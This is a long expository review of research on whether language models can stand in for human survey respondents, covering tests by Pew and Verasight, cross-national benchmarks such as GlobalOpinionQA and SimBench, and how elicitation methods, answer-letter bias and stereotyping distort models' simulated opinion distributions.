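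The models tested in both papers are now outdated, but later tests show the same pattern of fairly accurate averages that hide larger errors in the detail. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* summarizes the company's first tests, in which synthetic samples came within four percentage points of real polls on frequently asked political questions. Within subgroups the average error was 10 points, and it reached 30 points in the smallest ones, where the human survey's sampling noise is also largest.

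### Pew's own test

In September 2026 Pew published its own test, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), which used "digital twins", synthetic respondents that a model plays from profiles of individual people. Such a profile gives the model more detail than "pretend you are a Democrat", so in principle it should let two Democrats differ. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), an earlier study of the method, includes versions with a full profile, a summary, demographic details alone and an empty profile. The empty profile is a useful control because it shows whether the information in the other versions improves the results.

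Pew's twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that the twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal when the public was more divided.

Both errors could arise if every twin gives the most likely answer for someone of its party. Suppose 70 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats support a policy. Support among the twins would be 100 percent for Republicans and zero for Democrats, so a 30-point gap would grow to 100 points. If 75 percent of Republicans and 60 percent of Democrats support a policy, support among the twins would be 100 percent in both parties, and the 15-point gap would disappear. This is only a possible explanation of Pew's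 results, but it shows how the same model can exaggerate group differences on some questions and erase them on others.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on seven topics including health, crime and employment. The models answered as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Depending on the topic, they either compressed or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. They erased real differences on questions about experience, such as access to services, and exaggerated differences by education, sex and race on some other questions.

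The most damaging result in Ratto's study is that the models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the average answer of the whole survey. A model can do worse than this baseline even when it correctly predicts which of two groups is more supportive. Suppose 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of another, equally large group support a policy. The average, 50 percent, is off by 5 points for each group, while a model that answers 70 and 30 percent is off by 15. The baseline requires a real survey, so it is not an alternative for someone who has no human data. But for someone who has a national figure and hopes to use a model to estimate opinion in each group, these models would have given less accurate estimates than the national figure itself.

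Ratto also found larger errors for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, which is consistent with Pew's result for Black adults. Sampling noise may account for part of these gaps, but it can't explain much of Pew's result for Republicans, because they are a large share of the population. Pew had already said in an overview of AI and polling that models represent Republican viewpoints less accurately than Democratic ones, and that they tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

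Pew and Verasight both have a stake in the answer because their work is interviewing people. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center Is – and Is Not – Using AI in Our Work*, states that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion, and that its American polls rely on a panel of roughly 10,000 randomly selected adults. Readers may reasonably discount a pollster's opinion of a technology that could replace it. But disputing Pew's finding would still require human answers, and Ratto reached similar conclusions using ten surveys and a different method.

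### Polls a model may already have read

Pollsters publish their questions and results, and news sites repeat them, so the web pages used to train a model may contain the same percentages that a researcher later tests it on. Machine learning researchers call this contamination. If the model then outputs that 62 percent of Americans hold some view, the researcher can't tell whether it estimated the figure from other information about Americans or reproduced the published result.

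How much contamination matters depends on the test. OpinionQA measures the answers a model gives by default, and having a poll in its training data does not make a model answer like the public. A model could correctly report that 62 percent of people favour a policy and still choose the answer in favour every time. The risk is much greater when a researcher asks a model to predict a group's answers, which is the purpose of silicon sampling. Argyle and colleagues tested GPT-3 partly on elections that its training data could have covered in detail. That data probably did not include the individual respondents' votes, but it did include plenty of reporting on who votes for whom.

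Accuracy on familiar poll questions may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a report for Verasight by Morris, Leff and Enns, describes a system called THESEUS that came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress, both questions that pollsters ask constantly. On newer or less prominent questions, the error was as high as 12.8 points. Using newer models or feeding in live news did not help, and going from 500 synthetic respondents to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. More respondents reduce random error in a human poll, but almost all the error here came from the model, and generating more answers does not correct it.

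The difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions does not prove that the model was remembering polls. Obscure questions may be harder for a model for the same reason they are harder for a well-read person, which is that people have written less about them. The clean solution is to collect the model's answers before the human ones exist. Verasight did this for 14 competitive US Senate races in November 2026. For each state it drew 1,000 synthetic voters from a detailed breakdown of the population, which it had adjusted to fit the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then supplied the probability that each would vote for each candidate. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with averages of real polls from the same day:

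| | Synthetic voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the two-party margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, of 14 | 9 | 10 |

Root-mean-square error is a kind of average that gives extra weight to large misses. Verasight correctly concludes that the synthetic voters did not match the accuracy of real polls, but the margin is small for a test with only 14 races. Much of the error in both columns is a shared lean towards Republicans. Without that lean, the errors are about 6 points for the synthetic voters and 5 for the polls. The synthetic voters also started with a lot of human data, so the model had to add only how people of each type would vote. Verasight regards elections as arguably the best case for the method.

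The errors within groups are more informative. Compared with a survey of actual voters, the synthetic voters got the direction of most divides right but understated their size. They were worst on young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose party does not determine their answers. Pew, by contrast, found that divides were exaggerated. One difference is that Verasight used a probability for each synthetic voter, so an 85 percent chance of voting Republican could stay at 85 percent instead of being counted as a certain vote.

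The lean towards Republicans is also a reason to interpret Pew's finding cautiously, since a model can misrepresent Republicans without underestimating how many people will vote for them.

Verasight also collected answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study before that survey's results came out. These questions should be a better test than the Senate races because they cover a much wider range of subjects than a choice between two candidates.

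### What the questionnaire leaves out

Even an uncontaminated poll tests a model only on questions that pollsters chose and answer options that they wrote. Experts pick the subjects and check the wording, and the answers are easy to compare because everyone chooses from the same list. But an opinion missing from the list is also missing from the measured human distribution. If the survey about library fines had offered only "fines" and "no fines", people who would fine adults but not children would have had to pick one. A model could then match the survey exactly without ever producing their view.

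The multiple-choice format also differs from ordinary use, since few people ask a chatbot to choose a letter. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their tests with other prompt wordings and with the options in a different order, and report that their results held up. This rules out some effects of presentation, but they left open whether the leanings they measured would appear in conversation or in longer written answers, where there are no options to choose from.

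The human answers may themselves be inaccurate. Respondents sometimes give the answer that sounds respectable, and Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that Pew's panel has had this problem. Opinions also change, so a poll's percentages describe opinion only at the time it was taken. One of OpinionQA's polls measured approval of Joe Biden during the weeks when Pew asked, and a model that fails to match the result may be describing opinion in a different year.

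A newer difficulty is that people can use AI to fill in surveys for money. In an example from Pew Research Center, someone with five automated accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day at $1 a survey, could make $30,000 a month from surveys that anyone can join. Pew's own panel is a poor target because it selects members at random, allows each only one account, and sends them fewer than two surveys a month on average, paying about $11 each. A benchmark built on open online surveys lacks these protections. If enough of its "human" answers came from language models, a model could score well by resembling other models.

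## Comparisons across countries and kinds of question

American polls cannot show how well a model represents people in Turkey or Thailand. They also mainly measure opinions, and a model that matches people's opinions may not match their choices in a moral dilemma or a gamble. Several newer benchmarks cover many countries, and one adds tasks that have little to do with politics.

### National opinions in 2023

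Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic built GlobalOpinionQA in 2023 from 2,556 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 2,203 came from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, which interviews a representative sample of at least 1,200 adults in each country. A model's score for a country is its similarity to that country's answers (1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance), averaged over questions.

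They tested a single model, a chatbot that Anthropic had trained mostly on English text and on feedback mainly from North Americans. It answered under three conditions:

- **Default:** the prompt contained only the question.
- **Country-prompted:** the prompt asked how someone from a named country would answer. The researchers did this for six countries.
- **Translated:** the question was in Russian, Chinese or Turkish. The model did the translating, and native speakers gave a sample of its translations average ratings above 4.6 out of 5.

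By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Naming a country in the prompt generally made that country the closest match. Translating the questions did not have the same effect, and answers to the Russian versions were still closer to American, Canadian and some European opinion than to Russian opinion.

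The model's answers could still differ widely from those of the closest country. One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent, but 41 percent of Americans chose it, as did 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians.

Prompting with a country's name could also replace one error with another. About 31 percent of both Americans and Russians consider sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. By default, the model gave that answer a probability of 0.8 percent. When prompted to answer as "someone from Russia", it gave "morally unacceptable" 73.9 percent and "morally acceptable" 0.5 percent, although 42.1 percent of Russians chose the latter. Its answers with this prompt overstated how conservative Russians are on this question and understated how much they disagree.

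On another question, naming the country and using its language produced opposite answers. When the model was asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, its response matched the view of 57 percent of Turkish respondents, that the government should be able to stop people from publicly calling for violent protests. When it was asked the same question in Turkish, its response favored free speech.

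The list of countries describes one model from 2023, so it is now mostly of historical interest. As a ranking, it was also never fully reliable. Pollsters do not ask every question in every country, so the countries' averages can cover different questions. The objection that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues raised about American subgroups also applies to countries, because some publics are easier to match than others, regardless of what a model has learned about them.

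### Religion and local languages in Asia

In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) adapted Santurkar and colleagues' OpinionQA method to 12 Asian countries and territories. They took their human answers from three Pew surveys about religion and society, completed in India in 2021 and in East and Southeast Asia in 2024. They hired human translators for the local-language questions instead of using a model.

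Their main finding is that models represent opinion on religion less well than opinion on other subjects. GPT-4o-Mini's alignment score was 95.2 percent on non-religious questions and 90.2 percent on religious ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.6 and 89.9 percent.

I would not put much weight on that gap.

How well models do on religious questions compared with other questions depends on the measure. On Jensen–Shannon divergence, GPT-4o-Mini did about equally well on both, and Gemini did slightly better on religious questions. GPT-4o-Mini's alignment score was lower on questions about demographics (88.8 percent) than on those about religion. An even spread of answers might itself score differently on religious questions than on others.

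In contrast to the 2023 results, Shankar and colleagues report that local-language prompts brought small open models closer to public opinion on religion. Switching from English to Sinhala cut the Jensen–Shannon figure for Gemma 3 12B in Sri Lanka from 0.47 to 0.32, and switching to Korean cut it for Mistral 7B in South Korea from 0.53 to 0.48. The benefit of using the local language is uncertain, however, because the Hellinger distance, another measure that ignores the order of the answers, fell only from 0.49 to 0.47 in Sri Lanka and did not change in South Korea.

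Scores need careful reading. For example, Llama 3.2 1B has a reported alignment of 0.95 in Taiwan, which is nearly perfect, but a reported Jensen–Shannon figure of 0.88, which is close to the worst possible. The two scores cannot come from the same set of four-option questions. Even if 0.88 is the distance and not the divergence, the divergence would be 0.77. Total variation distance is never smaller than the divergence, so at least 77 percent of the probability would have to move by one step or more, and alignment could not exceed about 0.74. The most likely explanation is that the alignment score comes from non-religious questions and the Jensen–Shannon figure from religious ones.

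### Flattened countries and caricatured ones

A model can come fairly close to each country's answers and still get the differences between countries wrong. It may make them too small (flattening) or too large (caricature). Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, propose a way to tell which has happened. For each question, they average the countries' opinion distributions, giving every country equal weight. They then measure how far each country lies from that average:

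CD = average over questions and countries of JS(country's answers, average answers)

They calculate this once for the model's simulated respondents and once for real people, and divide:

CDP = CD(model) / CD(people)

A CDP below 100 percent means the model understates the differences between countries (flattening), and one above 100 percent means it exaggerates them (caricature). Suppose 60 percent of people in one country and 40 percent in another support a policy. A model that predicts 55 and 45 percent has a CDP of about 25 percent, and one that predicts 80 and 20 percent has a CDP of about 1,000 percent. CDP grows roughly with the square of the predicted gap, so a CDP of 500 percent means the predicted differences are a little more than twice their real size.

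Chae and colleagues tested four open models on six World Values Survey questions in six countries, and on a 50-item personality test in three. They simulated 300 respondents per country with each of three kinds of profile:

| Profile given to the model | CDP |
|---|---|
| Only the country where the person was born and lives | 184–501% |
| A one-line persona, expanded into a fuller profile | 44–99% |
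| Many personal attributes, drawn from a fixed list | 14–59% |

The profiles with many attributes reduced the differences between countries the most, yet they had the smallest Wasserstein distance from the real answers in seven of eight comparisons. A researcher who looked only at distance would have chosen them. The differences shrank partly because the method draws attributes from the same list for every country, so simulated Kenyans and simulated Germans have much the same mix of personalities and beliefs.

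Chae and colleagues also show why ordinary distance measures miss errors in national differences. They replaced each country's real survey answers with the international average, which erased all national differences. The resulting error was only 9.3 percent of a typical model's error on the World Values Survey, and 2.3 percent on the personality test. This is small compared with models' other errors, but national differences are what someone comparing countries wants to study.

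CDP measures the size of differences between countries but not their direction. If the model in the example swapped the two countries, predicting 40 and 60 percent, its CDP would still be 100 percent, so it needs to be reported alongside a distance score. CDP also doesn't measure disagreement within a country, which a model can lose even if it preserves the differences between countries. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that models better aligned with a culture tend to produce less diverse answers within it.

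### SimBench and tasks other than opinion

SimBench, which Hu and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, puts 20 datasets into one format. Some are opinion surveys, including OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. In others, people choose between gambles, decide whom a vehicle should hit, rate jokes or answer factual questions. The participants come from more than 130 countries, although all the questions are in English.

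The overall score averages two tests. One has 7,167 questions about all the participants in a dataset, with at most 500 questions from any one dataset. The other has 6,343 questions about narrower groups, such as people of a certain age or religion. Both use the scale described earlier, on which an even spread of answers scores 0.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the top score at publication, 40.8, which means its error was about 40 percent lower than that of an even spread across the answers. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 followed with about 34.5 each, and most of the 45 models scored below 20.

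Hu and colleagues found that within a family of models, each doubling in size adds roughly the same number of points to the SimBench score. Extra reasoning before answering made little difference, raising o4-mini's score from 27.8 to 29.0 and lowering Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 40.8 to 39.5. Across eight models, a small sample, SimBench scores correlated very strongly with scores on a test of broad knowledge (0.94) and much less strongly with scores on a test of advanced mathematics (0.48). Post-trained models scored higher than their base versions on questions where people agree, but lower on those where people are most divided.

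The best models did well on ordinary survey questions about attitudes and worse on gambles and moral dilemmas. On datasets about manipulativeness, conspiracy beliefs and humour, they often did worse than a guess that every answer was equally common. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training discourages models from taking on unpleasant or unusual outlooks. That is a plausible explanation for the poor results on manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs, but less obviously for the failure to predict which jokes people like.

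Models also did worse at representing specific groups than at representing the whole population. The drop was about 10 points for groups based on how religious people are, 5 for political groups, and between 1 and 2 for age and gender groups. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ the most, so the drops are probably smaller on typical questions.

All of these scores come from models that companies have since replaced, so 40.8 is not necessarily the limit for current models. The evidence on recent models comes from other tests and is discouraging. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) simulates the participants in 15 social science experiments. Three frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5, distorted the distribution of human responses more than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model. In one experiment, all three gave identical responses within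 each condition. Chiron, a model built to predict human behaviour, had a distribution error of 0.076, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for the other four models.

This seems to contradict SimBench's finding that bigger models do better, but the tasks differ. SimBench asked post-trained models to estimate what percentage of a group would choose each answer, instead of having them answer as individual members of the group.

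### Predicting individuals

Other benchmarks test whether a model can predict one person's answer from a description of that person. *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used more than 480,000 respondent records from the International Social Survey Programme, which covers over 30 countries and ten subjects. Models predicted only 30 to 40 percent of individuals' answers correctly.

People with the same age, sex and education often disagree, so no method could predict every person's answer from these details. A model's accuracy should therefore be compared with that of a simpler method. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) makes this comparison using ten questions from the General Social Survey in the United States and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries, with about 100 respondents per question. Its main baseline is a lookup table that takes a person's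 demographic details and returns the most common answer among similar people in a separate half of the survey data.

None of the four models was more accurate than the table. On the American questions, the table was right 58.9 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at best matched it. On the World Values Survey, the table was right 38.8 percent of the time, while the models were right between 17 and 28 percent of the time.

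The comparison slightly favors the table, because it already contains thousands of real answers to the question. A model that does worse than the table could still be useful for a question that nobody has asked yet. Accuracy is also a bad test of distributional pluralism because always guessing the most common answer scores best, as with the biased coin.

Chen and colleagues therefore also scored the probabilities that models stated, using log-loss, which penalizes a low probability on the answer a person gave. On average, the true probabilities get the lowest loss. On the American questions, Sonnet 4.6 had a loss of 0.84 and the table had 0.81. On the World Values Survey, the losses were 1.88 and 1.85. The models still did worse than the table, but by much less than the accuracy figures suggest. Stated probabilities also matched the overall distribution of people's answers far better than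 the models' single answers did.

More worryingly, the models stereotyped people heavily. Chen and colleagues measured the share of variation in answers that a trait explains, from 0 percent if groups give the same answers on average to 100 percent if knowing someone's group is enough to know their answer. Political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent in the models' answers. On a World Values Survey question about whether government or individuals should be responsible for people's welfare, education groups differed by less than 5 points among real people and by 74 points in a model's answers. Someone using those answers to plan a campaign would target an educational division that barely exists.

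The larger Llama 3.3 70B predicted individuals better than Llama 3.1 8B, but it stereotyped more strongly on most comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also stereotyped more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

### What the benchmarks agree on, and why their scores don't compare

Across the benchmarks, models represent a whole population better than the groups within it. Given a short label such as a nationality or a political leaning, they often produce an exaggerated version of the group. Examples include the Russian case in GlobalOpinionQA, the caricatured countries in Chae and colleagues' study, and the stereotypes that Chen and colleagues measured. In SimBench, models do particularly badly with religion and politics. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), all nine models tested also omitted some response categories that people used in the European Social Survey.

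These findings are less independent than they look, because the benchmarks share much of their data. GlobalOpinionQA, Chae and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all use the World Values Survey. SimBench contains GlobalOpinionQA and also draws on the survey programme behind SocioBench. A flaw in one of these surveys could affect several benchmarks at once.

The scores themselves measure different things. Take the earlier question about trust in the local council, which 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of people answered from "a great deal" to "not at all". Here is how three ways of answering it would score:

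| Model's answers | SimBench score | 1 − Jensen–Shannon distance | OpinionQA alignment | Accuracy on individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shares as the people | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30% |
| Spread evenly | 0 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 25% |
| Always "a great deal" | −200 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 40% |

The model that never varies its answers has the worst score on the first three measures but the best accuracy. So SimBench's 40.8 and SocioBench's 30 to 40 percent can't be compared, although both look like scores out of 100.

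A score of 100 can mean different things on different benchmarks. On SimBench, it means matching the human data exactly. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026), it means being as close to the human data as a second sample of people would typically be. Suppose the distance from the survey results is 0.20 for an even spread of answers, 0.10 for a model, and 0.05 for a second human sample. If both benchmarks used the same distance measure and gave the even spread a score of zero, the model would score 50 on SimBench's scale and 67 on the other.

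The choice of distance matters less when everything else stays the same. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports the same trends with four distances on a task about political parties. A comparison between two models is therefore safest when both answer the same questions about the same people and researchers obtain their answers in the same way.

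## Experiments on how a model's opinions are elicited

Researchers obtain a model's opinion distribution in three main ways, and the results can differ widely for the same model and question.

### The three methods

**Answer-letter probabilities.** The OpinionQA method takes the model's next-token probability for each answer letter and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. It is quick and involves no random sampling, but companies do not always reveal the probabilities. Anthropic did not, so Meister and colleagues couldn't use the method on its models. OpenAI's interface gave Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues only the five most likely tokens. For most questions, none of GPT-4's five was an answer letter until they told the model to reply with a single letter.

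In **repeated sampling**, the researcher asks the same question in many fresh conversations and counts the answers. This works with any model and lets the model write a few sentences before choosing. The results depend on the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, lower values make the most likely tokens even more likely, and 0 always selects the most likely token. A variant that uses less computation asks for 30 answers in a single reply, but these are not independent, because each depends on the ones before it.

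**Verbalized distribution.** The researcher asks what percentage of a group would choose each option and copies the percentages from the reply.

Suppose a survey asks whether a city should close its main street to cars on Sundays. Here is how one (invented) model might do on it:

| | Yes | No | Not sure | Total variation distance from the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 40% | 50% | 10% | |
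| Answer-letter probabilities | 96% | 3% | 1% | 0.56 |
| 100 replies that give reasons first | 70% | 5% | 25% | 0.45 |
| Percentages the model states | 35% | 50% | 15% | 0.05 |

If every reply were a single letter and the temperature were 1, repeated sampling would converge on the letter probabilities. Here the model first writes about traffic and local shops, which changes the probability of each final answer. The stated percentages are different because they are the model's estimates of other people's opinions. A person could also favour closing the street and correctly estimate that half the city is against it.

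### Describing opinion and sampling from it

Meister and colleagues compared these methods on three sets of questions. They drew 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, with the answers of Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and white people. They drew another 100 from GlobalOpinionQA, on which countries disagree strongly. The third set was new and meant to test tastes that reveal political or cultural values less directly. For this set, 346 Americans each read summaries of 26 books from a *New York Times* list of 235 and rated how likely they were to read each book, from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

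For sampling, they used the variant with 30 answers in one reply. These are the average total variation distances when the prompt named a group:

| Model | Letter probabilities | 30 answers in one reply | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Anthropic Opus | not available | 0.325 | 0.226 |
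| Anthropic Haiku | not available | 0.309 | 0.254 |

Guessing an even spread across the answers scores 0.363. All three models with available letter probabilities did worse than this when measured by those probabilities, and better with the other two methods. A study that used only letter probabilities would have concluded that GPT-4 could not predict these groups' opinions.

GPT-4's letter probabilities contained useful information but were far too concentrated. When the researchers flattened them by raising the temperature, the distance fell from 0.550 to 0.273. They chose the temperature that best fitted the human answers, so this is not a fair test of prediction. Raising the temperature barely helped Llama 3 70B, where the distance fell from 0.495 to 0.469.

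Meister and colleagues call the difference between the last two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap:

gap = (distance when sampling) / (distance when stating percentages) − 1

The gap ranges from 9 percent for GPT-3.5 to 44 percent for Opus. Some of it may be sampling error. If the models' 30 letters behaved like random draws, a rough calculation suggests that sampling error would account for most of GPT-3.5's gap but less than a third of Opus's.

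In a simpler test, the researchers made sure the model had the right information by telling GPT-4 how often a biased coin lands heads, then asked it to simulate a flip. Its probabilities for "H" and "T" were far from the figure in the prompt, although the percentages it stated and its sequences of 30 flips were both close. *Sample What You Say* reports an extreme case with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Told that a coin lands heads 0.5 percent of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8 percent. Across a range of such tasks, the best remedy without further training reduced the model's error by only 19 percent.

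### Steering, books and the human baseline

Meister and colleagues tested two ways of steering a model towards a group. In persona steering, they asked the model to simulate an answer from a group, such as "a group of Democrats". In few-shot steering, they added five related questions with the group's real answer percentages. To make copying less useful, they started with the ten most similar questions and kept the five whose answer distributions differed most.

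These are the distances for the percentages that the two best models stated:

| | OpinionQA: GPT-4 | OpinionQA: Opus | Books: GPT-4 | Books: Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group named | 0.400 | 0.452 | 0.230 | 0.210 |
| Persona | 0.181 | 0.238 | 0.248 | 0.285 |
| Persona and five examples | 0.179 | 0.146 | 0.208 | 0.207 |
| Even spread | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

Naming the group greatly improved predictions on political questions but made predictions about books worse than assuming an even spread of answers, partly because of stereotyping. Averaged over the five models, simulated Democrats said they were "very unlikely" to read a book 13 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for real Democrats, and "very likely" 25 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent. Giving the models real examples reduced the error.

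The low scores on books are less informative than they look because only about 18 people from each group rated each book. With so few ratings, even a model that gave the true shares would have an average distance of roughly 0.15, not far below the even spread's 0.223. Noise in the ratings can't explain why adding a persona made the predictions worse, though, because the ratings were the same in both conditions.

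The researchers also paid people to do the models' task on OpinionQA and the books, with four people estimating the percentages for each question. They left out GlobalOpinionQA because it would have required people who knew each country well. The human guesses had an average distance of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4, the best model. An even spread would have scored about 0.30 on these questions.

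Meister and colleagues were unimpressed that GPT-4 beat people at this task. Earlier research had found that people are bad at guessing the opinions of the opposing party, and nobody would accept a social survey in which respondents guessed what others think. People were barely better at guessing the opinions of their own group. On OpinionQA, when they had only the group's name to go on, their guesses had an average distance of 0.297 for their own group and 0.322 for the opposite one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The baseline therefore shows that GPT-4 guesses better than an ordinary person, but a pollster needs much more than that.

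### Asking in separate conversations

Thirty answers in one reply are a poor guide to what a model would say in 30 separate conversations, because within one reply it can adjust later answers to balance earlier ones. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, used separate calls, mostly to GPT-4o. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model picked 42 in 78 percent of calls. When they asked it to choose A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, it chose A in all 200 calls. Swapping the percentages made it switch to B, so it was using the instruction but always choosing the option with the higher percentage.

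In the next experiment, GPT-4o answered each of 100 OpinionQA questions once as each of 100 personas, defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers had an average distance of 0.46 from Pew's results, compared with 0.22 when a single call asked for the percentages directly. Drawing the personas from the actual Pew respondents did not help.

Part of the problem was that each persona's answers hardly varied. In a smaller test that ran each pair of persona and question 50 times, 57 percent of the pairs produced the same answer every time. One real person could reasonably be this consistent, but a persona with six traits stands for many people who disagree with each other.

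Raising the temperature can't realistically fix this. For some of the distributions that Jang and colleagues asked for, the model favoured one option so strongly that a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, and the interface allows at most 2. Varying the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt worked better. It cut the distance from 0.46 to 0.36, and the simulated gaps between Democrats and Republicans tracked the real ones more closely, so the variation did more than add noise. Asking the model for percentages still gave much better results.

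The percentages that models state may look more accurate because of contamination, since Pew's results are public. *Beyond Averages* (2026) avoids this problem by using unpublished data from a 2010 experiment on how Koreans buy instant noodles under 12 kinds of promotion. Repeatedly sampled answers matched the differences between promotions fairly well but did not reproduce how much people varied, especially in the number of packets they bought. Sampling therefore also fails to reproduce the spread on data that models are unlikely to have seen.

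### A wider comparison

In the largest comparison of methods, *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) generated 32 million simulated answers to American and German political surveys, using ten open models and eight elicitation methods. Percentages stated by the model came closest to the answers of groups within the population. One of the surveys covered the German election of 2025, which most of the models could not have read about. When validating SimBench, Hu and colleagues also found that stated percentages beat letter probabilities for every post-trained model they tested.

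The best method for groups was not always the best for individuals. When predicting one person's answer, where only the most likely option counts, Ahnert and colleagues generally got the best results by making the model choose a single valid option.

Having the model write out its reasoning before answering did not consistently help in their tests, and in *Beyond Averages* it made the match with human answers worse. Reasoning helps a model find the correct answer to a mathematics problem, but a question about which noodles a simulated person would buy has no single correct answer.

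### The order and labels of the options

Letter probabilities have a further problem, which is that a model may favour a letter whatever answer it stands for. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured this on the 25 census questions described earlier by shuffling the answers while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. For a question with k options, they define

A-bias = (average probability of choosing "A") − 1/k

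Each answer is labelled "A" equally often, so a model that responds only to the content of the answers scores zero for A-bias, the tendency to choose whichever answer is labelled "A". All 43 models showed substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, some of which chose "A" nearly every time. Instruction tuning did not remove it.

The effect of answer order can look like an opinion or a fact about the population. For example, the census question about sex lists "male" first, and GPT-2's answers seem to represent a mostly male population. Reversing the options makes that population seem mostly female.

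In that experiment "A" always came first, so the models might have been favouring the first position instead of the letter. The researchers therefore shuffled the letters as well, so that "A" could label the second or third option. Base models tested this way showed both biases, and the letter bias was usually stronger. The researchers suspected that models prefer "A" because it is a common first word in English sentences. When they relabelled option B as "I", another common first word, small models favoured "I" over "A". Using letters that are about equally common, such as R, S and N, somewhat reduced the letter bias but increased the position bias.

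People's answers also depend on the order of the options, so pollsters often shuffle them. Averaging a model's answers over the different orders corrects for the same problem. Suppose a model gives option "A" a probability of 0.9 on every yes-or-no question. Its probability of "yes" is 0.9 when "yes" comes first and 0.1 when "no" does, so the average is 0.5. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 in either position, the average is still 0.9.

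After this correction, the base models' answers were almost evenly spread on every question. In the census data, nearly everyone answers "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year, while people split almost in half on the question about sex, but the models' answers were about equally spread on both. This doesn't show that the models had balanced views, because a corrected answer of 50 percent can come from a model whose choice had nothing to do with the question, as in the example.

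The post-trained models' corrected answers varied from question to question, but they were not generally closer to the census. Post-training seemed to bring the answers closer only among models with more than 70 billion parameters.

Later models are less erratic, but answers from the standard letter-probability method still depend heavily on how the options are presented. Ahnert and colleagues checked whether simulated people gave the same answers when the options were reversed or when letters replaced their full text. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 for the letter-probability method, 0.60 for stated percentages and 0.74 for a single forced choice.

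### When the stated and chosen answers disagree

Despite their success, stated percentages may not describe the model at all. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compares a model's letter probabilities, which it calls the "behavior distribution", with its stated percentages, which it calls the "knowledge distribution". It tests three open models on World Values Survey questions for 66 countries and regions.

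When the prompt named no country, a model's most likely answer letter matched the answer with the highest stated percentage on only 56 to 68 percent of questions, depending on the model. The invented model in the first table is an example of a mismatch. Its most likely letter is the one for "yes", but it gives "no" the highest percentage. Some mismatches matter less than others, because a small change would reverse the order of a stated split of 41 to 39 percent.

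The two distributions also differed greatly in spread. The human answers had an average entropy of 0.77, where 1 is an even spread. Entropy ranged from 0.17 to 0.51 for the letter probabilities, which is far too little disagreement, and from 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated percentages, which is slightly too much.

That excess explains a strange result. The stated percentages of one model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, matched Mongolia better than any other country except the United States, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text and the prompt did not mention Mongolia. Mongolians' answers happen to be spread nearly evenly over the options, so a model that hedges on every question will resemble them. Comparing the model with an even spread makes this clear:

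| | Alignment of the model | Alignment of an even spread | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 0.092 |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 0.025 |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 0.017 |

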